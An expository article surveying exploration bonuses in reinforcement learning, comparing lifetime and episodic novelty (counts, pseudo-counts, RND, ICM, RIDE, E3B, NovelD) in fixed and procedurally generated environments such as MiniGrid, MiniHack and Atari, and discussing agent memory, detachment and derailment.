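# Novelty and count-based exploration bonuses in procedurally generated and changing environments

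## Exploration bonuses and environments that differ between episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When rewards are rare, designers often add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The best-known bonuses date from 2016 to 2018, and their inventors tested them mostly in video games whose layout stays the same between attempts. Researchers have since turned to environments that an algorithm rebuilds for every attempt, where some bonuses that worked in the older games guide the agent poorly.

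### Six rooms and one reward

The Farama Foundation's *Multi Room* page describes a task that shows why rare rewards are hard to learn from. The agent has to cross a chain of two, four or six rooms, opening doors on the way, to reach a green square in the last room. It can turn left or right, move forward, and open or close a door.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard vocabulary for such problems. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces and which doors are open. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, and it gives each state either a single action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt, which ends at the goal or the time limit. Together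 these form a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

The return is the sum of the rewards that follow. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37 to the return at the start. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return.

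In the room-crossing task, the agent earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the green square and nothing anywhere else. This task reward, which the designer specified, is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. Until the agent first reaches the green square, it has no reason to prefer one action to another, and its behaviour stays close to random.

An agent moving at random rarely gets through a chain of rooms, because the chances of passing each door multiply. Suppose it gets through any given door in time on one attempt in ten. Five doors separate six rooms, so about one episode in 100,000 ends at the goal. The other 99,999 all return zero whatever the agent did, so it learns nothing by comparing them. The Farama Foundation describes the task on its page as "extremely difficult to solve using RL alone".

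Measurements from larger environments are consistent with this. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a random agent gets a key about once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room about once every few million. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a nine-room map in the 3D shooting game Doom, where even an optimal player needs about 350 steps to get from the farthest room to the only reward. They considered it futile to rely on reaching a reward by chance in all but the simplest environments.

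### Paying for unfamiliar states

Random action is what Amin and colleagues, following a classification from 1992, call undirected exploration. Directed exploration uses what the agent has already experienced to decide where to go next, and an exploration bonus is the most common way of doing this with neural networks. The agent receives the task reward r plus a bonus b multiplied by a weight β:

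total reward = r + βb

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes a weighted sum of this kind as the main approach. Researchers call r the extrinsic reward and b the intrinsic reward. The designer has to choose β, usually by trying several values. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) chose 0.05 after a coarse search.

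The agent now maximises r + βb, while the designer still wants only r. Burda and colleagues saw this difference in Montezuma's Revenge. Once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience. This behaviour doesn't add to the score, and the mismatch becomes a problem in its own right when designers use a bonus in environments for which nobody has tuned it.

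The oldest kind of exploration bonus shrinks as the agent visits a state more often. The usual form is b = 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that state, though some researchers have used 1/N.

| Visits N | 1/√N | 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The bonus uses a square root because, when an agent estimates an average from N observations, its uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/√N. This makes the bonus proportional to the agent's remaining uncertainty about a state. Bellemare and colleagues trace the form to an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008, which comes with a bound on how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour. They also cite Kolter and Ng's proof that no bonus falling as fast as 1/N can have such a guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

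In the six-room task, the agent wanders around the first room during the first episodes, and the visit counts there climb into the thousands. A square just beyond the first door with four visits then gives a count bonus of 0.50, while a square with 10,000 visits gives 0.01. Learning shifts the policy towards the actions that lead through the door. The counts in the second room then rise, and soon the squares past the next door give the largest bonuses. The frontier, the boundary between explored and unexplored states, moves on room by room until the agent reaches the green square and the task reward begins to guide learning.

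Count-based bonuses depend on states recurring. Some detail nearly always differs between game screens or camera images, so almost every count is 0 or 1 and the bonus no longer distinguishes familiar states from new ones. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count N with an estimate, called a pseudo-count, from a model that assigns each observation a probability. If that probability is ρ before the model learns from the observation and ρ′ just afterwards, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). An image that resembles many earlier ones thus gets a high count even if the agent has never seen that exact image.

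**Random network distillation (RND).** Burda and colleagues dropped counting altogether and measured familiarity by the error of a neural network. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and freeze it. This target network turns any observation s into a list of numbers f(s), which have no meaning of their own.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce f(s) on the observations that the agent meets.
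3. Pay the agent the squared distance between the two outputs, b(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², where f̂ is the predictor.
4. Divide this bonus by a running estimate of the spread of the bonus returns, so that its scale stays steady between games and over the course of training.

The method relies on the fact that neural networks generally make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased, much as a count bonus falls with N.

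*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that RND's results depend on how the designer initialises the random network, and that its bonus fades as the predictor adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target network's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

The earlier **intrinsic curiosity module (ICM)**, by Pathak and colleagues, rewards the agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. It predicts learned features instead of raw pixels, because an agent predicting pixels could keep earning a bonus by watching leaves blow unpredictably in the wind. A feature map φ turns each state into a vector, and an inverse dynamics model is trained to predict, from φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), which action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with that prediction, so training does not push φ to represent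 them. A forward model then predicts φ(sₜ₊₁) from φ(sₜ) and the action, and the bonus is proportional to its squared error.

ICM's inverse dynamics features protect against noise that the agent doesn't cause, but it is less clear that they protect against noise in the effects of the agent's own actions. Burda and colleagues trained a comparison agent with a forward-model bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, with the game set to repeat the previous action at random. The agent stayed near the boundary between two rooms, where a repeated action could determine which room came next, and no model could predict the repeats. Researchers call this failure the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching a screen of static. The experiment doesn't test ICM directly, because the comparison agent used random features, whereas ICM learns its features. But the agent's current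 room is the kind of information an inverse dynamics model would keep. RND avoids this problem because its predictor has to match a fixed, deterministic function of the current observation.

### From one layout to many

Montezuma's Revenge was the main benchmark for these methods. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most agents before 2016 scored close to zero. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. Two years later, the best RND agent often found 22 rooms. RND averaged 8,152 points at the end of training, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a bonus, and the forward-model comparison averaged 400.

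Those 24 rooms are the same in every episode. The game is a fixed environment, which the papers call a singleton, and an agent can do well in one by memorising what works at each spot. Randomly repeated actions prevent it from replaying an exact sequence of button presses, but the doors and ladders stay in the same places. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, cite a series of studies, most of them from 2018 to 2020, in which agents overfitted to the single environment they were trained in. The agents generalised poorly, and small changes to the environment damaged their performance considerably. Some behaviour can still transfer. Pathak and colleagues found that an agent trained on curiosity alone in one Doom map also walked along corridors in a new map with new wall textures. But a high score in one layout is weak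 evidence of how an agent will do in another, and this is the main reason researchers moved to procedurally generated environments, in which an algorithm builds a new layout for each episode, usually from a random seed.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, use the contextual MDP to describe such environments formally. To the states, actions, transition probabilities P and reward function r of an ordinary MDP it adds a set of contexts C and a probability distribution p(c) over them. The context is whatever determines the environment for one episode, such as the seed. An episode then runs like this:

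1. Draw a context c from p(c).
2. Draw an initial state s₀ from p(s₀ | c).
3. At each step take an action aₜ from the policy π(· | sₜ), collect r(sₜ, aₜ), and draw the next state from P(· | sₜ, aₜ, c).

One policy has to serve for every context, and the aim is to maximise its expected return averaged over them:

J(π) = E_c [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | c, π ) ]

where E_c is the average over contexts drawn from p(c). A policy that is perfect on one map in a thousand and lost on the rest scores close to zero. A fixed environment is the special case with a single context. Where the context is a random seed the number of contexts is effectively infinite, and where it is one of a collection of simulated houses Henaff and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 1,000.

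### The test environments

The room-crossing task comes from MiniGrid, a library of two-dimensional worlds made of tiles. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) explains that each tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall or a key, that the agent has seven actions and often sees only part of the grid, and that by default it earns a reward only when it completes its mission. Most MiniGrid environments generate a different room in each episode, according to *Rank the Episodes* (2021). *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) still describes MiniGrid as a standard for reinforcement-learning experiments, though *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists its few object types and small set of actions as limitations.

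NetHack looks broadly similar but is a much richer game, in which the player descends through more than 50 randomly generated dungeon levels. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) made the full game available to learning agents, partly to test whether they generalise. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) then introduced MiniHack, which lets researchers build small tasks from NetHack's more than 580 monster types and 450 items. Samvelyan and colleagues noted that existing methods could by then solve all of MiniGrid's tasks. They copied some of these tasks into MiniHack, where designers can make them harder. MiniHack's *MiniGrid* family, for example, includes a version of the room-crossing task with added monsters. In another version, the walls are lava and touching them ends the episode. Henaff and colleagues (2023) measured returns close to zero on that version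 for agents without a bonus. A MiniHack observation combines a symbolic picture of the map, a line of text such as "the wall is solid rock", and a list of statistics that includes the agent's position and a step counter.

Habitat is the most lifelike of the group. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) describe it as a fast, photorealistic 3D simulator for training virtual robots. The agent moves through scanned interiors and sees them as camera images, so two observations are rarely identical.

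When the layout changes between episodes, visit counts from earlier episodes can mislead an agent. Henaff and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent that has often visited the top-left corner of one map has no reason to avoid the top-left corner of another, where the goal may be. But a position count kept throughout training treats the two corners as the same frequently visited place. Pseudo-counts, RND and ICM also draw on everything the agent has seen since training began, whereas several later bonuses measure novelty within the current episode.

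## Lifetime novelty and episodic novelty

Exploration bonuses differ in how far back the record of visited states goes. Lifetime novelty measures how unfamiliar a state is compared with everything the agent has seen in training. Episodic novelty uses only what the agent has seen in the current episode, and the record is cleared before the next one.

For a count bonus, the difference comes down to when the counter returns to zero. Henaff and colleagues, in their 2023 study, compare these two bonuses:

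lifetime bonus = 1/√N(φ(s))

episodic bonus = 1 if Nₑ(φ(s)) = 1, and 0 otherwise

N is the number of visits since training began, and Nₑ is the number of visits in the current episode. Both include the current visit. The feature map φ maps a state to the feature whose visits the bonus counts, such as the agent's position.

If an agent has gone through a doorway 9,999 times in training, the lifetime bonus for the next crossing is 0.01. The episodic bonus for that crossing is 1 if it is the agent's first in the current episode, and 0 otherwise. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) calls this first-visit bonus the salesman reward, because the agent's problem resembles that of a travelling salesman who has to visit many cities.

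Designers want a lifetime bonus to shrink with repeated visits so that an agent explores elsewhere once it has searched a room thoroughly. This makes sense only if the room stays the same in later episodes.

### How a lifetime bonus goes flat

A bonus guides exploration only if some states earn more than others. Suppose an agent has 200 steps per episode on a map of 10 by 10 cells, and the walls and goal move between episodes.

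Suppose the designer counts whole observations, and each observation includes a step counter, as in MiniHack. No observation recurs, so N is always 1 and every step earns a bonus of 1. An episode of 200 steps then earns 200 whether the agent searches the whole map or keeps walking into the same wall, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

That is exact only if all episodes last equally long. Where reaching the goal ends the episode, a constant bonus slightly favours staying away from the goal, because each extra step adds to the total bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight β of 0.005, 200 steps of constant bonus are worth about 0.43 at the start of the episode, compared with a task reward of at most 1.

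Now suppose the designer counts only positions. After 5,000 episodes the agent has taken a million steps, so the 100 cells average 10,000 visits each and the bonus is about 0.01. A cell with 8,000 visits gives 0.011 and one with 12,000 gives 0.009. These small differences reflect where the walls stood in earlier maps. If the current episode's goal is in a corner, nothing draws the agent there. A larger β doesn't help, because it multiplies every cell's bonus by the same factor.

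| What the bonus counts | Corner not yet visited today | Cell visited a moment ago |
|---|---|---|
| Whole observations, over all of training | 1 | 1 |
| Positions, over all of training | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Whole observations, in this episode | 1 | 1 |
| Positions, in this episode | 1 | 0 |

Only the last of these bonuses distinguishes the unexplored corner from the cell the agent has just left. Resetting the counts restores a bonus that old visits have used up, but it doesn't help when states never recur. In that case, the designer has to choose a feature map under which some states count as the same. Henaff and colleagues tested position counts on generated MiniHack maps. Agents with the lifetime bonus solved a single repeated map but earned almost no reward when no map repeated, while the episodic bonus still worked.

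RND and ICM keep no counts, but their bonuses can also become uniformly high or uniformly low, depending on how their networks generalise. If a new layout contains colours or textures that RND's predictor handles badly, the error is high throughout the layout, much as a count-based bonus is when no observation recurs. If the predictor generalises well from old layouts to new ones, the error is low everywhere, including in rooms the agent hasn't entered this episode.

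Burda and colleagues considered an extreme version of this second problem, in which the predictor matches the random network on every possible input and so gives no bonus at all. They argued from their test with handwritten digits that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. However, the test compared zeros with other digits, and two generated rooms made of the same tiles are probably much more alike than two different digits are.

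ICM bases its bonus on the prediction error of its forward model. A door opens the same way in every maze, so the error for opening one can become small even when the room behind it is new. But the model cannot predict what a newly generated room contains, so its error may stay high wherever unseen tiles come into view.

Researchers usually attribute the failure of lifetime bonuses to a lack of recurring states. *Rank the Episodes* gives this explanation, and *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) adds that an agent becomes trapped around newly generated states. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) likewise expected an agent to treat two states as different when only an irrelevant detail, such as wall texture, had changed. In their measurements, however, the bonuses mostly fell to very low values.

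### The same bonuses in one maze and in many

Raileanu and Rocktäschel introduced RIDE, a bonus for actions that change the agent's learned representation of its environment. They divide this bonus by the square root of an episodic visit count. To compare RIDE with older bonuses, they trained agents in MultiRoomN10S6, a MiniGrid task with ten rooms to cross. They removed the task reward because an agent that finds the goal by luck can change its behaviour completely. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, with 200 steps per episode, either in one fixed maze or in a new maze each episode.

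| Bonus | Farthest room, one fixed maze | Farthest room, generated mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |

In the fixed maze, an agent acting at random explored all of the first room but never reached the second, so all four bonuses helped there. In generated mazes, the three lifetime bonuses lost most of their benefit.

Part of that loss could come from the learning problem, since a policy for many mazes is harder to learn than a policy for one. But the RIDE agent got through all ten rooms with the same learning algorithm and policy network, so neither prevented an agent from crossing generated mazes. The room numbers come from heat maps of where the agents went, and Raileanu and Rocktäschel don't report how much these numbers varied across training runs. The one-room difference between Count and RND is therefore weak evidence,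 but the drop from the 9th room to the 4th or 3rd is much harder to attribute to chance.

Counting may have held up best because MiniGrid observations are simple. The agents saw only a small patch of tiles in front of them, and the same patch can appear in many different mazes.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel also compared fixed and generated versions of ObstructedMaze2Dlh, a harder task with the task reward switched on. The agent has to fetch an object from a maze where the doors are locked and blocked by balls, and the keys are hidden in boxes. When the maze and its contents stayed the same, the Count agent, the RND agent and an agent without any bonus all learned the task. In generated mazes, only RIDE solved it.

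This result is weaker evidence about bonuses than the ten-room comparison, because the agent without a bonus also succeeded in the fixed maze and failed in the generated ones. Switching to generated mazes therefore made the task harder even without a bonus, probably because the agent could no longer memorise a route.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tracked the size of the bonuses during training on MultiRoomN12S10, which has twelve larger rooms. The Count, RND and ICM bonuses fell to very low values early on, while RIDE's remained higher even after 100 million frames. By then the RIDE agent had reached the goal in the farthest room, the Count agent had explored about half of the maze, and the RND and ICM agents were still in the first two rooms.

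The early fall fits the idea that the agents had used up their bonuses. But Raileanu and Rocktäschel averaged the bonus over the states each agent visited, and an agent stuck in two rooms visits familiar states. A low average could therefore be a result of being stuck as well as a cause of it.

They also recorded the average bonus for each type of action, over 100 episodes on one random map:

| Bonus | Opening a door | Turning | Moving forward |
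|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.0041 | 0.0035 | 0.0034 |
| ICM | 0.0082 | 0.0074 | 0.0086 |

An agent has to open doors to make progress in this task, but RND gave only a slightly larger bonus for opening them than for turning on the spot, and ICM gave a smaller one than for walking forward. These averages can be misleading. On an easier task with seven small rooms, RND and ICM showed the same even pattern after training, although the agents had learned to reach the goal. Averaging by type of action also hides differences between places, such as between a door at the frontier and one the agent has opened many times.

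Another test does suggest that states that never recur cause problems. Raileanu and Rocktäschel added a ball to the seven-room task that changed to a random colour whenever the agent performed a particular action. The Count agent took longer to learn, which they attribute to the growing number of rare states. The ICM agent also did worse, because its forward model could not predict the next colour.

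### Resetting novelty in each episode

The idea of resetting the record each episode is older than its use in generated environments. Stanton and Clune (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Search*, distinguished across-training novelty from intra-life novelty, which correspond to lifetime and episodic novelty. They were addressing a different problem, which can arise even in an environment that never changes. The novelty bonus for a place may fade before the agent can make use of that place.

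Stanton and Clune give the example of a hallway with a locked door at the end and a key somewhere else. An agent with a lifetime bonus may explore the hallway first, use up most of the bonus there, and only then find the key. It then has no incentive to take the key back to the door. This assumes that the hallway counts as the same place whether or not the agent holds the key, which Stanton and Clune expected with neural networks. With episodic novelty, the hallway is worth visiting again in every new game, and the agent earns as much by exploring it after finding the key as before. The agent is then more likely to try both orders and find the one that opens the door.

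In a second example, an agent in a cross-shaped maze has to swim to go west and climb to go east, and a larger task requires both skills. A lifetime bonus may send the agent west until it can swim, then east until it can climb. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, so the agent may end up only able to climb. An episodic bonus resets each episode, so it continues to reward both branches.

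Stanton and Clune tested the idea on twelve Atari games. Their method, DeepCS, works as follows:

1. Divide the screen into square tiles, usually 16 pixels wide, with a separate grid for each room of the game.
2. Read the agent's position from the game's memory.
3. Give a bonus of 1 when the agent touches a tile for the first time in the current game, and 0 otherwise.
4. Clear the grid when a new game begins.

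The agent also received the grid as a second image, so it could see where it had already been. In Montezuma's Revenge, Stanton and Clune multiplied the task reward by 0.25 and the bonus by 0.75. They trained 25 agents for 640 million frames each, and the median score was 3,500 points. The same learning algorithm without a bonus found the first key only in a handful of episodes. In earlier work, two versions of pseudo-counts, which measure lifetime novelty, had reached 3,439 and about 3,705 points. The best DeepCS agent and the best pseudo-count agent each explored 15 of the 24 rooms.

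Episodic novelty thus did about as well as lifetime novelty in a fixed environment. The comparison favours DeepCS somewhat, because it read the agent's exact position from the game's memory while pseudo-counts worked from the screen. Results in the other games varied widely. In Seaquest, a single-screen shooting game, DeepCS almost doubled the median score of the algorithm without a bonus, from 1,791 to 3,443. It scored far below the improved pseudo-counts in Private Eye (1,105 compared with 15,806) and Venture (12 compared with 1,356).

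The Seaquest result is surprising because the agent had touched nearly all the tiles after about 700 frames, and the bonus then almost disappeared for the rest of the game. Stanton and Clune suggest, without testing it, that visiting the whole screen taught the agent to steer, which helped it dodge enemies and come up for air.

None of these games generates new layouts, so the experiments don't show that resetting helps when layouts change. That evidence came later, from RIDE and the methods that followed it. But resetting alone is often not enough. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed everything from RIDE except the episodic count, the agent solved none of their MiniGrid tasks. Henaff and colleagues had more success with episodic counts in MiniHack, but they counted positions and gave a bonus only for first visits. A bonus of 1/√Nₑ, which shrinks with repeat visits instead of dropping to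 zero, performed worse.

A bonus that resets each episode also has drawbacks. Stanton and Clune point out that it rewards the agent for entering every dead end in every episode, however often it has done so before. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) argues that episodic bonuses based on state similarity tend to reward random or uninformative states early in exploration, when the agent has few states in memory for comparison, and so waste many samples. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes an episodic count bonus for agents that learn several tasks and later return to them. In an ablation with 20 runs, the added exploration did not help consistently. It can lead an agent to new solutions for the current task while making what it has stored less useful later.

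Resetting also limits how the designer can treat the end of an episode. Burda and colleagues found that RND agents explored more rooms of Montezuma's Revenge when the value of future bonuses carried on past a game over, so that the agent lost less if a risky jump failed. They confined the task reward to each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat the cycle. An agent could exploit an episodic bonus in the same way, because every state near the start becomes new again after a game over. The designer therefore has to stop counting future bonuses at the end of the episode, and loses the advantage that Burda and colleagues found.

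Because of these weaknesses, many later methods combine both kinds of novelty. Stanton and Clune recommended this, citing earlier work in a simple maze where the combination did better than episodic novelty alone. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Never Give Up, which multiplies an episodic bonus by a lifetime one. *Go Beyond Imagination* also multiplies the two, using a lifetime count and the growth of the current episode's record of states.

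### Why the agent needs memory

In an ordinary MDP, the reward depends on the current state and action. An episodic bonus also depends on where the agent has already been in the episode, since a cell gives 1 on the first visit and 0 on the second. A lifetime bonus also depends on history, but it changes slowly. After 10,000 visits, one more visit lowers it by less than a millionth, so the agent can treat it as fixed within an episode.

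*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* points out that a count bonus depends on the past only through the visit counts. An agent that could see the counts would again face a fixed reward rule. The difficulty is the number of possible records, which is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a map of 100 cells even if each cell is recorded only as visited or not.

Suppose an agent is at a junction with an unexplored passage on each side, and it sees only the nearest tiles. It goes left, finds a dead end and comes back. The junction looks exactly as it did before, so an agent without memory must use the same probabilities on both visits. If it goes left with probability p, it takes a different passage each time with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. An agent that remembers the dead end can always choose the other passage.

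Designers therefore usually give such agents a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. All of Raileanu and Rocktäschel's agents had one. Stanton and Clune's grid image supplied the same information from outside the network. To test how much the image mattered, they removed it but kept the bonus. Scores hardly changed in Seaquest. In Montezuma's Revenge they dropped significantly because fewer agents got out of the first room, although at least a quarter of the agents still did as well as those with the grid. Agents that did leave the first room matched the full method.

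In a fixed game, an agent may not need a record of the tiles it has visited, because it can learn one long route that never repeats a tile. In a generated maze, it has to find the route during the episode, so remembering where it has been should matter more.

### Testing episodic bonuses with different kinds of memory

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests how much an agent's memory changes the effect of an episodic bonus. It combines six networks with either no bonus or one of two episodic bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B extends episodic counting to learned features. NovelD rewards steps from familiar to less familiar states, but only on the first visit in an episode. Five of the networks keep a fixed-size summary of the past: the older recurrent designs GRU and LSTM, and the newer RetNet, GatedDeltaNet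 and Mamba-2. The sixth has no memory.

They trained ten agents for each combination, with the same learning algorithm and a bonus weight of 0.03. They calculated both bonuses from observations alone, without the agent's memory, so neither bonus was tailored to a particular network.

In their first environment, MysteryPath, an invisible path leads from the start to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same during an episode but changes between episodes, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember the safe steps. In the second, MiniGrid's MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. Guessing succeeds half the time. The agents saw only a three-by-three area of tiles, so they had to look for the first object. The table gives the share of successful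 episodes near the end of training.

| Network | Path, no bonus | Path, E3B | Object, no bonus | Object, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

On the invisible path, all five networks with memory performed about equally poorly without a bonus. E3B more than tripled the success of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet but hardly helped GRU and LSTM, so the variance between the five networks' average scores became about 63 times as large. NovelD produced nearly the same pattern. With E3B, the agent without memory fell from 0.062 to 0.002. The bonus led it to try new steps, but it could not remember which were safe.

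In the object task, the bonus helped most where the network had been doing no better than guessing. GRU and LSTM, which had gained almost nothing on the path, reached nearly perfect scores. They only had to remember which object they had seen, and the bonus made them go and look at it. The bonus also narrowed the gap between the networks, but Malegaonkar and colleagues caution that the size of this effect depends on the measure. It almost disappears on a log-odds scale. The slight drop for Mamba-2 with E3B could be due to chance.

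In a third task, the agent received ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse order. It had nothing to explore, and no bonus changed any network's success rate by more than 0.08.

Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the task reward on the invisible path. When they rewarded each step of progress along the path, E3B became harmful, lowering the average success of the five networks with memory from 0.486 to 0.386. When they instead gave an equally frequent but useless reward for returning to known tiles, the success of all five fell to 0.07 or less without a bonus, and E3B raised RetNet to 0.55 and GatedDeltaNet to 0.62. The usefulness of a bonus therefore depends on whether the agent can already learn from the reward what it has to remember, as well as on how often the reward arrives.

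In another variant, each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for reaching the goal. A perfect agent never steps off the path, so the penalty doesn't change the best policy. Without a bonus, every network ended with a success rate of zero, because the agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet recovered to success rates between 0.55 and 0.59. The average NovelD bonus per step was only about 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong step, so the recovery cannot simply come from the bonus outweighing the penalty.

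Malegaonkar and colleagues tested whether a bonus improves what the network stores by training simple classifiers to read the relevant facts from its internal state. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet's success on the path rose from 0.17 to 0.62, but the classifier's accuracy score rose by only 0.016. In the object task, the classifiers could read the object's identity fairly well from GRU and LSTM agents trained without a bonus, yet those agents still chose at random. This suggests that the bonus changes what the agents do more than what they remember. The evidence is weak, because each comparison used only two trained agents, and in the object task the classifier could read the object even from an untrained network.

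The path and object tasks require memory even without a bonus, so the results cannot separate the memory an agent needs to follow a changing episodic bonus from the memory it needs to solve the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues also didn't test a purely lifetime bonus, which might depend on memory just as much in these tasks. But their results show that the same episodic bonus can look excellent or useless depending on the network that receives it, which testing only one network would not reveal.

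## Detachment and derailment

An agent with a lifetime bonus can stop exploring too early even in an environment that never changes. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggested two reasons, detachment and derailment, and introduced an algorithm designed to avoid both. In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising frontier and stops trying to reach it. In derailment, the agent still tries to return to a promising state, but its exploratory actions throw it off course.

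*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) gives fuller definitions. It calls a state interesting if there is evidence, such as a low visit count, that the state could lead to new areas. Detachment happens when the algorithm stops visiting such a state before it has explored the area thoroughly. An agent that learns only from the task reward is almost certain to become detached, because it leaves little-explored areas for whichever area gives the most reward. Ecoffet and colleagues claim that even an exploration bonus often fails to prevent this.

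Later researchers have tended to blur the two terms. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) treats them as a single "detachment-derailment" problem. *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which combines ICM with Go-Explore for teams of agents, attributes derailment to the bonus for rarely visited states. But the remedies differ, since a detached agent needs a better memory and a derailed agent needs less randomness on its way back.

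### Two corridors

Suppose an agent starts each episode between two corridors. The left one is 150 squares long with a goal at the end, and the right one is a shorter dead end. The agent receives a count bonus of 1/√N.

1. By chance, the agent goes left first. Each new square pays 1, so it learns to walk further and further, until it regularly reaches square 100.
2. Some random actions then take it into the right corridor. The squares there also pay 1, and the policy shifts to the right.
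3. Over thousands of episodes, the agent explores the whole right corridor, until a visit to any square in it pays about 0.01.
4. The last 50 squares on the left would still pay 1 each. But the 100 squares leading to them now pay only about 0.01 each, so nothing along the way draws the agent back.

The agent has used up the bonus on the way to the frontier, but the bonus beyond it is intact, so it isn't obvious why the agent doesn't walk back. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying on familiar squares forever for a bonus of 0.01 per step has a discounted return of 1. Walking 100 steps to the left and then crossing the 50 new squares returns about 14 more than that. An agent with accurate value estimates would therefore turn left immediately.

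The advantage of going left would shrink to about 0.26 if the frontier were 500 steps away, and to about 0.002 if it were 1,000 steps away. A difference of 0.002 could easily be smaller than the errors in a neural network's value estimates.

For a frontier 100 steps away, detachment also requires the agent to have forgotten something. While it trains on the right corridor, each update changes network weights that also determine its behaviour on the left. Through this process, called catastrophic forgetting, the network can lose both its estimate of what lies on the left and the actions needed to get there. Aubret and colleagues also attribute detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting.

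The agent then has to find the frontier again, which is harder than the first time. On its first trip, every square gave a fresh bonus, but now it has to cross 100 squares that give almost none. An agent that steps left or right at random would get that far in about one 200-step episode in a trillion.

A replay memory, which stores past steps so that the network can train on them again, would help with forgetting, but only while it still contains steps from the left corridor. A memory of a million steps holds 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, and the agent may well spend more episodes than that on the right. Ecoffet and colleagues add that very large memories make training less stable. The designer would also have to recalculate the stored bonuses, because a step that earned a bonus of 1 when the agent first took it may now earn 0.01.

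Making the bonus decay more slowly would help less. If it fell as 1/N^¼, a square with 10,000 visits would give a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.01. But the squares in the right corridor would also give 0.1, so the agent would have no better reason to turn left. It would also take longer to finish with the right corridor.

Another possibility is to let the bonus grow back. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a bonus that Sutton proposed in 1990, which increases with the time since the last visit. This would eventually make the left corridor attractive again. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent could then go on abandoning one corridor for the other endlessly.

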